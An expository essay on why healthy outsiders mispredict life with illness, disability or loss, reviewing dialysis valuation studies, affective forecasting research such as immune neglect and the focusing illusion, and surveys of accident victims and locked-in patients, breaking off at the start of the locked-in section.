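# How outsiders mispredict life under illness, poverty and loss, and whether their errors vindicate the people who live it

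## The disagreement between people who live in a condition and people who imagine it

People who have never lived with a serious illness, a disability, poverty or a bereavement usually expect it to feel worse than people living with it say it does. An early measurement of this disagreement concerned kidney dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed, usually for three or four hours, three times a week. In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, Sackett and Torrance (1978) described the physical, social and emotional effects of various illnesses and asked people to value them. On a scale from 0 to 1, dialysis patients rated life on dialysis at 0.56, while healthy people rated it at 0.39.

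Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) cite those figures in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. The study included only 29 people on dialysis, compared with 246 members of the public, according to a review in de Wit (2002), *Economic evaluation of end-stage renal disease treatment*. *Disability and Well-Being*, in the International Encyclopaedia of Ethics, gives different figures for the same study, 0.52 for patients and 0.32 for the public. Sackett and Torrance found that values varied with a disorder's label and duration, so the two pairs of figures may come from different versions of the dialysis scenario. The patients' figure is higher in both pairs, by 0.17 in the first and 0.20 in the second.

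Later studies mostly found the same, though with smaller gaps. Of the 38 that de Wit reviewed, 22 found higher values among patients, 2 found lower ones, 3 gave mixed results and 11 found no difference. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) pooled 30 studies. The average gap was 0.05 with the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to be in full health. It was close to zero with the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a cure. The time trade-off gap was 0.02 when patients and others valued the same written description, but 0.24 when patients valued their own health. That last figure is based on only three comparisons, but it suggests that the gap depends a good deal on what patients have in mind when they answer.

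The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that disabled people on average rate their well-being somewhat lower than the rest of the population does, though not nearly as low as many non-disabled people assume. Philosophers call this mismatch the disability paradox, although it involves no contradiction. The two groups usually agree that the condition does some harm but disagree about how much.

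### Basic terms

An insider is someone now living in a condition, and an outsider is someone judging a condition they have never lived in. The same person can be both: a deaf woman who has never been poor is an insider on deafness and an outsider on poverty. Someone who has recovered from an illness is neither, and de Wit counts such people as a separate source of values.

An affective forecast is a prediction of how one or someone else will feel in a future or imagined situation, such as a graduate's expectation that she would be lonely if she took a job in a distant city. A valuation is a judgment of how good or bad a condition is, or of what one would give up to avoid it. A tenant who pays more rent to live away from a main road, for example, values quiet. Forecasts and valuations often match, but a couple may correctly predict that a baby will bring months of exhaustion and still value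 having the child above almost anything else.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings towards their earlier level while the circumstance that changed them persists. A pay rise that delights an employee in January may no longer lift her mood by summer, though she still receives the money. An adaptive preference is one shaped by the limits of a person's circumstances, so it is questionable how much weight it should carry. A clerk who has been passed over for promotion for ten years may say he never wanted to manage anyone, and his friends may wonder whether he would say so if he were offered the job. Feelings and preferences are different things, so evidence of hedonic adaptation is not by itself evidence of an adaptive preference, or vice versa.

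### Feeling, well-being and authority

A dialysis patient's valuation of 0.56 could mean different things, and writers on the subject often confuse them. It could describe how life on dialysis feels from day to day. Psychologists usually mean something like this by well-being, such as positive feeling or satisfaction with life. It could instead be a judgment of how good or bad the condition is for the person, which is closer to what philosophers mean by well-being. A man on dialysis may be cheerful most days and still think that the illness deprived him of a career he would have been good at. Sackett and Torrance asked for valuations of described states, so their figures bear most directly on this kind of judgment. Riis and colleagues nevertheless cite them as a sign of how patients experience their illness, which requires a further inference.

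A further question is whose judgment should govern decisions such as whether to have an operation or which treatments a health service should fund. De Wit calls the choice between patients' values and the public's primarily normative. Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues agree in *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, but want evidence about the reasons for the gap to inform the choice. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, gives evidence a larger role, arguing that an agency should use whichever group's values are more valid, and that validity depends on whether people's answers shifted because of an error or because of a real change in how they fare. That rule works well where one side has made a mistake. It helps less where both sides have the facts right but care about different things, and it doesn't help someone who thinks the public should decide because the public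 pays.

### Splitting the gap

To see what a gap between two ratings can contain, it helps to imagine two more ratings that nobody collects. Write O for the outsider's actual rating and I for the insider's. Let A be the rating that the outsider would give after learning exactly what life in the condition is like, feelings included, while keeping the same values and the same way of using the scale. Let B be the insider's own judgment expressed on the outsider's scale, so that a given number means the same thing to both. Then

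I − O = (A − O) + (B − A) + (I − B)

The equation holds whatever A and B are, because they cancel out. A − O is the outsider's forecasting error, the amount by which a wrong picture of life in the condition lowers the rating. B − A is the difference in values, since here both people have the same facts but disagree about what counts. The remainder, I − B, is the shift in how the insider uses the scale.

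Forecasting error here covers more than wrong ideas about dialysis. Riis and colleagues raise the possibility that healthy people remember their own bad moments more readily than their good ones, and so underrate their own mood and, in turn, everyone else's. The best-known shift in scale use is scale recalibration, where a person changes what they mean by a point on the scale without a matching change in what they feel. Shifts in scale use also include any tendency of patients to round their answers up to reassure the people who care for them or to avoid looking like complainers.

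The table splits the dialysis gap of 0.17 in two ways. The components are invented; only the total comes from the study.

| Part of the gap | If outsiders mostly misjudge | If insiders mostly use the scale differently |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error (A − O) | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Difference in values (B − A) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Shift in scale use (I − B) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total (I − O) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

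In the middle column, healthy people are badly wrong about dialysis, and full information would raise an outsider's rating from 0.39 to 0.53. In the right-hand column, the same information would raise it only to 0.42, and more than half of the gap between patients and outsiders comes from what patients mean by their numbers. Both columns fit the published ratings perfectly, so nobody can tell from the patients' 0.56 and the outsiders' 0.39 alone who is wrong, or whether anyone is.

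Parts of the gap can also be negative. If the two sides shared the same values but insiders marked their lives 0.08 more harshly than outsiders would, a gap of 0.17 would imply a forecasting error of 0.25. A finding of no gap therefore does not show that outsiders forecast well, because errors on the two sides may have offset each other.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a forecasting error and a difference in values. Peeters discusses a member of the public who imagines having rheumatoid arthritis and says that playing football would be impossible. That remark could reflect either one. The person may be dwelling on one loss and forgetting everything that would stay the same, or may not have foreseen that watching football could come to give much of the satisfaction that playing once did. Both would be mistakes about the future. But someone could foresee the new pleasure accurately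 and still think watching a poor substitute for playing, which would be a difference in values rather than a mistake about the facts.

Health researchers use the term "response shift" for changes in how a person uses a rating scale (recalibration), in what they value, and in what they think quality of life is. Peeters recommends dropping the term because recalibration is a measurement error, while a change in what someone cares about is a real change in the person.

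When the two sides differ in values, whether either is mistaken depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers give three main answers. Hedonists count pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists count getting what one wants. Objective theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for people over and above how they feel and what they want. Suppose a keen climber goes on dialysis, feels as cheerful as before and no longer wants to climb. A hedonist would find no loss. A desire theorist would find none either, provided that the climber's present wishes are the ones that count, but the problem of adaptive preferences casts doubt on that assumption. An objective theorist can say that the climber has lost something valuable and stopped missing it. So, as the International Encyclopaedia of Ethics observes, evidence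 that people adapt does not by itself settle how well off they are.

### Which studies can separate the parts

Riis and colleagues designed their study to distinguish between several of these explanations. They recruited 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education, and gave each a handheld computer to carry for a week. For most participants, it beeped at a random time in each 90-minute period of the day and prompted them to rate their current mood on five levels, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Participants also estimated how much of a typical week they spent at each level, and the healthy group estimated the same for an imagined life on dialysis.

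Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If patients exaggerate how good their lives are, their estimates of their mood for the week should be higher than the average of their momentary answers. If healthy people underrate their own mood, their estimates should be lower than their momentary average. If patients have adapted in ways outsiders didn't foresee, the patients' momentary mood should be good and the outsiders' forecasts of it should be much too low. The method relies little on memory, but a patient and a healthy person may still mean different things by "slightly pleasant", and it measures only how life feels.

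De Wit asked 165 dialysis patients and about a hundred students to value states of health that were imaginary to both groups and described without reference to kidney disease. In the worst, a person was confined to bed, unable to wash or dress, in extreme pain and extremely anxious. On the time trade-off, the students gave this state 0.20 on average, meaning they would have given up 80 per cent of their remaining years to escape it. The patients gave it 0.50. Students' ignorance of dialysis cannot explain that difference, and adjusting for the large age gap between the groups did not remove it. Perhaps patients value life in poor health differently, or perhaps illness has made them better at imagining other illnesses. De Wit observes that the patients compressed their answers into a narrower range than the students did, but adds that one could equally say healthy people stretch theirs, and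 doubts that anyone will ever establish which is right.

A time trade-off asks for years of life instead of a point between "bad" and "good", so scale recalibration affects the answers less. But considerations other than present health can also affect them. De Wit's interviewers had told patients to think only of their present health, yet some mentioned a coming wedding anniversary or the wish to see their grandchildren grow up. A refusal to trade years may therefore depend much more on how much a person values being alive than on how dialysis feels.

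Researchers can also give healthy people more information about a condition and ask them to rate it again. If their ratings rise, the increase is a rough estimate of their forecasting error, and any remaining gap between their ratings and those of patients must come from differences in values, differences in how the groups use the scale, or some remaining misunderstanding. The estimate depends on the quality of the information, however, since a vivid account of a contented patient could as easily raise ratings too far as correct them.

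The most direct way to measure forecasting error is to ask people for a forecast, then ask the same people how they feel after the event. This removes differences between groups, though a person's values and use of the scale may still change in the meantime. Peeters describes two studies of this kind, among people who had recently had a limb amputated or received a colostomy, an operation that brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen. They expected their well-being to improve considerably but later reported little improvement, so forecasts can also be too hopeful. These patients already had the condition when they made their predictions. It is much harder to question people beforehand, because researchers can't predict when an accident or a death will happen, so experimenters have often studied smaller events with known dates.

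## Experiments on how people predict their own feelings

In most of these experiments, participants predict, usually on a scale with seven to ten points, how happy they will be after an election, an exam or a small disappointment staged in a laboratory. Later they, or other people who have been through the event, rate how happy they are. Participants usually overestimate how strongly or how long the event will affect their feelings, a tendency psychologists call the impact bias.

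*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) lists six explanations for this mistake. People may misunderstand what the event involves, since "going blind", for instance, can mean a slow or a sudden loss of sight. They may hold mistaken theories about how much such events hurt. They may frighten themselves on purpose, like a student who imagines disaster to make himself start revising. They may start from how they would feel at first and adjust too little for the passage of time. Much of the research has focused on the other two explanations, immune neglect and focalism, and both could also lead outsiders to misjudge life with an illness.

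### Immune neglect

When something bad happens, people start to explain it away. A man who fails to get a job decides that the interviewer was a fool and that the commute would have been dreadful anyway. Gilbert and colleagues call such habits the psychological immune system. It seems to work best when people don't notice it, because an excuse gives little comfort to someone who recognizes it as an excuse. Gilbert and colleagues think people leave it out of their forecasts for the same reason. Before the interview, the man can imagine his disappointment, and he may know that disappointment fades, but he doesn't foresee that he will soon argue himself out of it. This failure to anticipate the psychological immune system is called immune neglect.

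Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this failure may even be useful, because someone who knew how easily he would get over a rejection might not prepare for the interview.

Immune neglect should distort forecasts about bad events only, since people rarely try to argue themselves out of a good mood. Gilbert and colleagues first looked for this pattern in ordinary life. Students at the University of Texas who had never been through a romantic break-up rated their present happiness at 5.27 out of 7 and predicted it would be 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42. Forecasts about good events were accurate. Single students predicted a happiness of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported between 5.71 and 5.91.

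Gilbert and colleagues also studied tenure decisions, because hardly anyone wants to be refused tenure, whereas some of the students may have wanted their break-ups. Tenure is a permanent post, for which American universities consider junior academics after some years. The researchers wrote to the assistant professors in the university's liberal arts departments, leaving out psychology and anyone due for a decision that year, and to everyone who had come up for tenure in those departments between 1984 and 1994. The assistant professors predicted how happy they would be at various points in the ten years after getting tenure and after being refused it. The former candidates rated their present happiness. Replies came from 33 of the 97 assistant professors, 47 of the 92 people who had got tenure and 20 of the 31 who had not.

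| Average happiness (1 to 7) | Success, predicted | Success, reported | Failure, predicted | Failure, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years after the decision | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected failure to leave them about 2.5 points less happy than success, but the difference among the former candidates was 0.5. For years six to ten, the assistant professors expected a difference of 0.7, and the difference among the former candidates was 0.6. The assistant professors knew that they would get over a failure, but thought it would take much longer than it apparently did.

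The study is weaker evidence that failing to get tenure does little harm. Only seven of the people who replied had failed within the past five years, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The forecasters and the former candidates were also different people. If those who dread failure most work hardest to avoid it, the people who fail will tend to be those who mind it least.

To get round that problem, Gilbert and colleagues questioned the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas, which George W. Bush won. Supporters of his opponent, Ann Richards, had predicted that their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07 out of 7. It was 5.33, slightly higher than before the election. Their opinion of Bush had risen too, although they had expected no change and he had not yet taken office. Apparently they had begun to accept the result. However,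 the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters.

Across these three studies, people overestimated the effects of bad events far more than those of good ones. This fits immune neglect but doesn't prove it, since people may simply expect a loss to hurt more than an equal gain would please them.

Gilbert and colleagues designed their job-rejection study to isolate the mechanism. They invited 91 women students to apply for a job testing products, which paid $25. Each applicant answered a list of questions into a microphone. Half believed that a single business student would decide alone, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The other half believed that three business students would listen to answers to relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if each independently judged her unfit. A rejection by one stranger who asked largely irrelevant questions is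 easier to dismiss than a rejection by a unanimous panel. Every woman then received a rejection letter. About half of them had already predicted how they would feel immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later. The table shows how these women's happiness changed from when they arrived, on a ten-point scale, alongside the changes they predicted.

| Change in happiness | Single judge, predicted | Single judge, reported | Panel, predicted | Panel, reported |
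|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −2.10 | −0.40 | −2.11 | −0.68 |
| Ten minutes later | −1.90 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −1.26 |

The women expected both kinds of rejection to hurt equally. Ten minutes after the letter, those rejected by the single judge were as happy as when they arrived, while those rejected by the panel were still more than a point below their starting level.

This design rules out explanations that the tenure study leaves open. The women knew exactly what the rejection would involve, so they cannot have imagined the wrong event, and little happened during the ten minutes to distract them. A mistaken theory about how much rejection hurts, or a habit of expecting the worst, could explain why they predicted too much unhappiness overall, but not why they expected to feel just as bad whether the rejection was easy or hard to rationalize. Immune neglect explains this because people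 who don't expect to rationalize have no reason to ask how easy it will be. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that the women were only putting on a brave face, since those rejected by the panel had just as much reason to hide their feelings and still reported being unhappy.

Still, the experiment was small, with about 20 women in each group in the table, and the disappointment was minor. The difference between the two groups after ten minutes was statistically significant, but the test of whether the forecasting error depended on fairness and time together was not. Both groups had also overestimated their initial unhappiness by about a point and a half, before they had much time to rationalize anything, so even in this experiment immune neglect can be only part of the explanation.

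Two other laboratory studies produced similar results. In one, students who thought well of themselves received an unflattering personality assessment. They felt better afterwards if they believed it came from a computer program than if they believed two experienced clinicians had agreed on it. Forecasters did not foresee this. In the other, women read a newspaper story about an infant who suffocated in a collapsing playpen. Readers were less upset when the parents and the babysitter had been careless, which gave them someone to blame, and again forecasters expected no difference. But in that version the child also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, so some readers may have been less upset because they thought less had been lost.

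### The focusing illusion

The focusing illusion can explain why people sometimes overestimate the effects of good events as well as bad ones, which immune neglect cannot. It is the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever feature of a life one is thinking about. When that feature is a single event, psychologists also call it focalism. For example, someone in Ohio who wonders what it would be like to live in California thinks about the sunshine, because it distinguishes California from Ohio. But someone who lives in California spends most of the day thinking about work, friends and dinner, so the person in Ohio overestimates how much the sunshine matters in the Californian's life.

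For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives, overall and in eleven respects, from −5 to +5. Others estimated how satisfied a student with their own values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Californians' and Midwesterners' overall satisfaction with their own lives differed by 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted an advantage of 0.64 points.

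The predictors were right that Californians were more satisfied with their winters. The actual difference was about four points, and Midwesterners had predicted 4.4. But they wrongly assumed that this would make Californians more satisfied with their lives. Midwesterners disliked their winters but were as satisfied with their lives as Californians were. An outsider could make the same mistake about dialysis by correctly judging that the sessions are tedious and then assuming that the rest of a patient's life is tedious too.

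This comparison has the same weakness as the one between dialysis patients and the public. Californians and Midwesterners may mean different things by "satisfied", and the study did not follow anyone who moved between the two regions.

The focusing illusion can also distort people's judgments of their own present lives. Schkade and Kahneman describe a survey that asked college students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. An interviewer who asks patients about their symptoms and then about their happiness may get a similar result.

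If narrow attention causes the error, broader attention should reduce it. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, a month or two before the two teams were due to play each other in November 1995. The fans predicted how happy they would be right after the game, and on each of the next seven days, if their team won and if it lost. About half of them first completed a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about an ordinary Monday or Tuesday just after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals, studying and seeing friends, then wrote down what they would probably be doing in each of the day's 24 hours.

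The fans who had filled in this diary predicted that the result would affect them less over the three days after the game. They also expected to think about the game less, which accounted statistically for part of the change in their forecasts. The diary made no difference to predictions for the moments right after the final whistle, when fans would be thinking about little else. Across the football studies, the diary reduced the impact bias but did not eliminate it. In further experiments, people predicted their reactions to imaginary national events, such as an accident that killed several astronauts. Thinking about other future activities again moderated their forecasts, apparently because they realized those activities would take their minds off the news. Researchers have since tried related exercises with people judging life with a disability.

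### The dispute over what people are predicting

Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that the forecast and the later report in these studies often answer different questions. In a typical study, a researcher asks people to imagine that their candidate has lost an election and then asks how happy they will feel "in general". After the election, the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning politics. People who have just imagined a defeat may take "in general" to mean "about the defeat", so they predict one feeling and later report another. An accurate forecast can therefore look like a mistake.

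To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students to predict their happiness about three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and to report it just after. Each time, they asked some students how happy they would be or were in general, and others how happy they would be or were about Barack Obama's victory. The wording greatly affected the reports but not the predictions. Supporters of John McCain, who lost, predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9 with either wording. After the election, those asked about their happiness in general were far happier than they had predicted, while those asked about the result were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. Obama supporters were less happy in general than they had predicted, but slightly happier about the victory.

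The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because it combines the supporters of both candidates, and it takes little self-knowledge to predict that a McCain supporter will be less pleased by an Obama victory than an Obama supporter will be.

In a separate study, Levine and colleagues asked students to imagine that their candidate had won the next election and to predict how happy they would be in general. When asked afterwards how they had understood the question, between 75 and 81 per cent said they had taken it to be about the election. These students predicted more happiness than those who had understood the question as intended.

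An experiment with exam grades tested whether two extra questions would make students' predictions more accurate. Some students answered only the usual question, about how happy they would be in general if their grade was lower than they expected. Others first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the question about general happiness was a different one. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. Among them, those who answered only the usual question had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and later reported 6.36. Those who answered the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so their average error was a third as large. Their predictions of how they would feel about the grade itself were almost exactly right on average (4.34 predicted, 4.04 reported).

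Gilbert and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection in 1998. They argued that someone who forgets that the election won't be on their mind a month later has made a real mistake about the future, and that this is focalism. Levine and colleagues agree that focalism exists, but they apply the word only to people who understood the question and answered it wrongly. They think many participants gave a good answer to a question the researchers did not mean to ask.

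Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies and sorted them by the question participants answered after the event. The table shows the average overestimate in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Later report | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
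| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the figure of 0.80 differed significantly from zero. It also came from the procedure that researchers had used most often.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. After their corrections, the figure for feelings about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after a delay, and from −0.01 to 0.50 immediately after the event. They objected especially to the definition of a delay, which included gaps of two minutes or a couple of filler questions. They pointed out that a woman who has just read about a child's death is surely still thinking about it two minutes later. They also suggested that the extra questions in the exam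 study might have widened the students' attention, as the football diary did.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered the point about delays with a new experiment. People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately after finishing the article averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered two filler questions, about the quality of the writing and how well it held their attention, averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. A very short distraction before the rating can therefore make a fairly accurate forecast seem inaccurate.

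That finding casts doubt on part of the playpen study, whose readers answered the same filler questions before rating their feelings. It does not explain why careless parents made the story less upsetting, because readers of both versions answered those questions. The job-rejection study is more of a problem for Levine and colleagues. The women had overestimated their unhappiness even in the questionnaire they filled in right after reading the letter, yet the meta-analysis counted the study as delayed, which gives some support to Wilson and Gilbert's complaint about classification.

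Levine and colleagues replied that both extra questions in the exam study were only about the grade, and that students who answered them did not expect to think about their grade any less than other students did. They also showed that the main contrast remained after their critics' corrections, with people still overestimating their feelings most when they reported how they felt in general after a delay.

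The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later. They disagree about how well people predict what they will feel while thinking about the event, and about how much of the usual error comes from misreading the question. The exam study suggests that misreading can account for much of this error. But even after the extra questions, disappointed students expected to be less happy in general than they turned out to be.

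The same ambiguity could affect outsiders. A healthy woman who says that dialysis would make her miserable may mean that she would be miserable whenever she thought about it, and a patient's cheerful mood on an ordinary afternoon does not prove her wrong. But if she concludes that dialysis patients are miserable most of the time, she is wrong about their lives, however she understood the original question.

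Feelings other than general mood are also worth predicting. Levine and colleagues point out that, years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it, while their general mood is much as it was before. A mood survey might show almost no effect, but it would be absurd to conclude that the death no longer mattered to them.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

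A forecast can be wrong and still carry information. Suppose Anna predicts a happiness of 2 after failing an exam and then reports 4, while Ben predicts 5 and reports 7. Both are off by two points, so their absolute accuracy is poor. But Anna predicted less happiness than Ben and reported less, so their relative accuracy is perfect.

Mathieu and Gosling (2012), in *The accuracy or inaccuracy of affective forecasts*, reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies in which a total of 1,074 people predicted their feelings about an event and later reported them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the predictions were more accurate in relative terms (who would feel happier than others) than in absolute terms (how happy each person would feel). Gosling gives the example of a clinic whose clients are usually less upset by a positive HIV test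 than they expected to be. Their predictions would mislead the clinic about how much distress to expect, but could still help it decide who most needs a counsellor.

Levine and colleagues give the average correlation in this meta-analysis as 0.28, so people's forecasts still accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how they later felt. Some of that may reflect temperament, since a cheerful person is likely to give high ratings both before and after an event.

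If healthy people had relative accuracy, meaning that they ranked illnesses correctly even while rating them all too harshly, a health agency could use their ratings to decide which illnesses were worse. Mathieu and Gosling's result does not show that healthy people can rank illnesses this way, because it concerns different people facing the same event, and the agency would need the same people to compare different conditions.

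### Later findings and exceptions

Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) later returned to romantic relationships in three studies, one of which followed people over time, and again found that forecasts were generally inaccurate. They also measured anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about whether a partner's love will last. Anxious people were less happy than others after entering a relationship, but their predictions hardly reflected this. They had misjudged something about themselves, so more information about the event would not have corrected the error.

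People sometimes underestimate their feelings too. Dolan (2024), in *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, describes research finding that most people expected to feel more strongly about the result than they did, but supporters of Donald Trump who had especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt more strongly than they had expected. The direction of the error can also vary between emotions. Runners have overestimated how nervous they would feel in a race and underestimated how proud they would be. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examined whether people could also foresee how that election would change their lasting psychological traits.

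### From one's own future to other people's lives

Most of these experiments concern events that are soon over. The tenure study was unusual in looking ten years ahead. Dore et al. (2016), who studied feelings about the September 11 attacks, wrote that nobody had previously measured the accuracy of forecasts over several years for an event of continuing national significance. Chronic illness is even rarer in this literature, although the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues pooled include one by Riis and colleagues of patients' mood on dialysis.

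Both mechanisms work differently for a chronic condition than for a disappointment. A rejected applicant can explain the rejection away once, but someone whose pain returns every night has no finished event to explain away. The focusing illusion depends on people's attention drifting to other things, and severe pain or an unpaid rent bill keeps drawing it back. Schkade and Kahneman themselves observe that people don't adapt to everything, since Midwesterners went on disliking their weather. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that people are likely to underestimate how bad chronic conditions are, particularly mental illness. So even if healthy people usually overestimate the effects of passing misfortunes, they may not overestimate the effects of depression.

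In most of these experiments, people predicted their own feelings. An applicant who imagines being turned down for a job at least knows how much she wants it. An outsider judging a stranger's life has to guess both what the stranger wants and how they will react. Schkade and Kahneman made this easier for their students by asking them about someone who shared their values and interests.

Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 other students about the moods of paraplegics, people whose legs are paralysed. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43 per cent of the time and a good mood 32 per cent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative put the figures at 20 per cent bad and 53 per cent good. Schkade and Kahneman attribute the difference to the focusing illusion, which is plausible, since a friend sees a paraplegic doing many things that have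 nothing to do with paralysis. But people may also hide their bad moods from their friends, or prefer to believe that a relative is happy. They did not ask any paraplegics about their own moods, so the survey could not show which group of students was closer to the truth.

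## Outsiders' predictions compared with insiders' reports

To test whether outsiders are right about a condition, researchers need predictions from people who don't live with it and reports from people who do, about the same feelings and on the same scale. Several of the best-known studies include only the reports. Riis and colleagues collected both for dialysis.

### Moods on dialysis

Riis and colleagues used a method called ecological momentary assessment. Its main advantage is that people don't have to sum up a whole week from memory. Such summaries tend to give too much weight to the best moments and to how things ended, so a patient who had long spells of mild gloom and one very good evening might sincerely remember a good week.

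Riis and colleagues scored the five mood levels from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Someone who felt slightly pleasant half the time and neutral the other half would average 0.5. Over the week, the 49 patients averaged 0.70 and the 49 healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups also reported similar levels of nine emotions, such as joy, anger and worry, and of pain, tiredness and satisfaction with life.

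At the end of the week, both groups read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how much time they would spend at each mood level living that life. The researchers told most of the healthy people to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year, which should have discouraged them from picturing only the first weeks. Their estimates still averaged −0.38, meaning that they expected unpleasant moods to outweigh pleasant ones. The patients' actual moods were mostly pleasant.

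| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The same week, recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Own typical week, estimated afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Life on dialysis as described | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The description seems to have been fair, since patients expected almost the same mood in the life it described (0.63) as in their own typical week (0.61).

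Patients do not appear to have exaggerated how good their lives were. Their estimate before the week was not significantly higher than their measured mood, and on average they recalled the week exactly right. They also acknowledged their illness, rating their health at 3.8 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), compared with 2.2 for the healthy people. The healthy people did underrate their own moods, by 0.16 beforehand and 0.23 afterwards. If they underrate everyone's mood by that much, this would explain at most about a fifth of their 1.08-point error about dialysis.

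Levine and colleagues object that people asked about happiness "in general" may answer a question about the event instead. That objection has less force here because Riis and colleagues asked for percentages of time that were supposed to add up to 100. A healthy person who thought dialysis would be miserable only during the sessions could have shown that in those percentages.

The two groups' measured moods did not differ significantly, but the study could easily have missed a small difference. With 49 pairs, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23. The published figures are consistent with patients being anywhere from slightly happier than healthy people to about 0.3 points less happy. But the healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point, from 0.67 in a typical week to −0.38. Even if the true difference was 0.3, they overestimated it more than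 threefold.

Patients seem to have made a similar mistake about health. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.83 that healthy people averaged. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients were imagining the lift they would get from recovering rather than the ordinary weeks of healthy people's lives. If so, patients can reliably report how dialysis feels but are poor judges of how much happier they would be without it, because they have to predict how they would feel.

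Riis and colleagues did not match the groups on temperament. If these patients were unusually cheerful by nature, they might really have averaged 1.16 in good health, and dialysis would then have lowered their average by nearly half a point. The healthy people would have been right that dialysis did harm, though they would still have exaggerated it.

### Accident victims and lottery winners

The most famous study of adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). On a scale from 0 to 5, its 29 paralysed accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, while 22 lottery winners averaged 4.00 and a comparison group of 22 people averaged 3.82. People often retell the study incorrectly, as showing that the victims ended up as happy as the winners. The victims were 0.86 points less happy than the comparison group, a gap of about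 a sixth of the scale. The measured difference between dialysis patients and healthy people was about a thirtieth of the scale used for them.

The popular account is partly right, since the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale and the lottery winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group.

The victims also rated how happy they had been before their accidents, giving an average of 4.41. The comparison group rated their own past at only 3.32. The victims may have been happier than most people, but losing the use of their limbs may also have made their earlier lives look better in retrospect, which researchers call the nostalgia effect. The drop of about 1.5 points between their remembered past and their present may therefore overstate how much happiness they lost. Brickman and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict how paralysed people feel, so their study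 cannot show that outsiders get this wrong.

### Locked-in syndrome

Few conditions sound worse to an outsider than locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. It leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to the 168 patients in a French association for people with the syndrome. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyze. They had been locked in for 1 to 28 years, with a median of 8.

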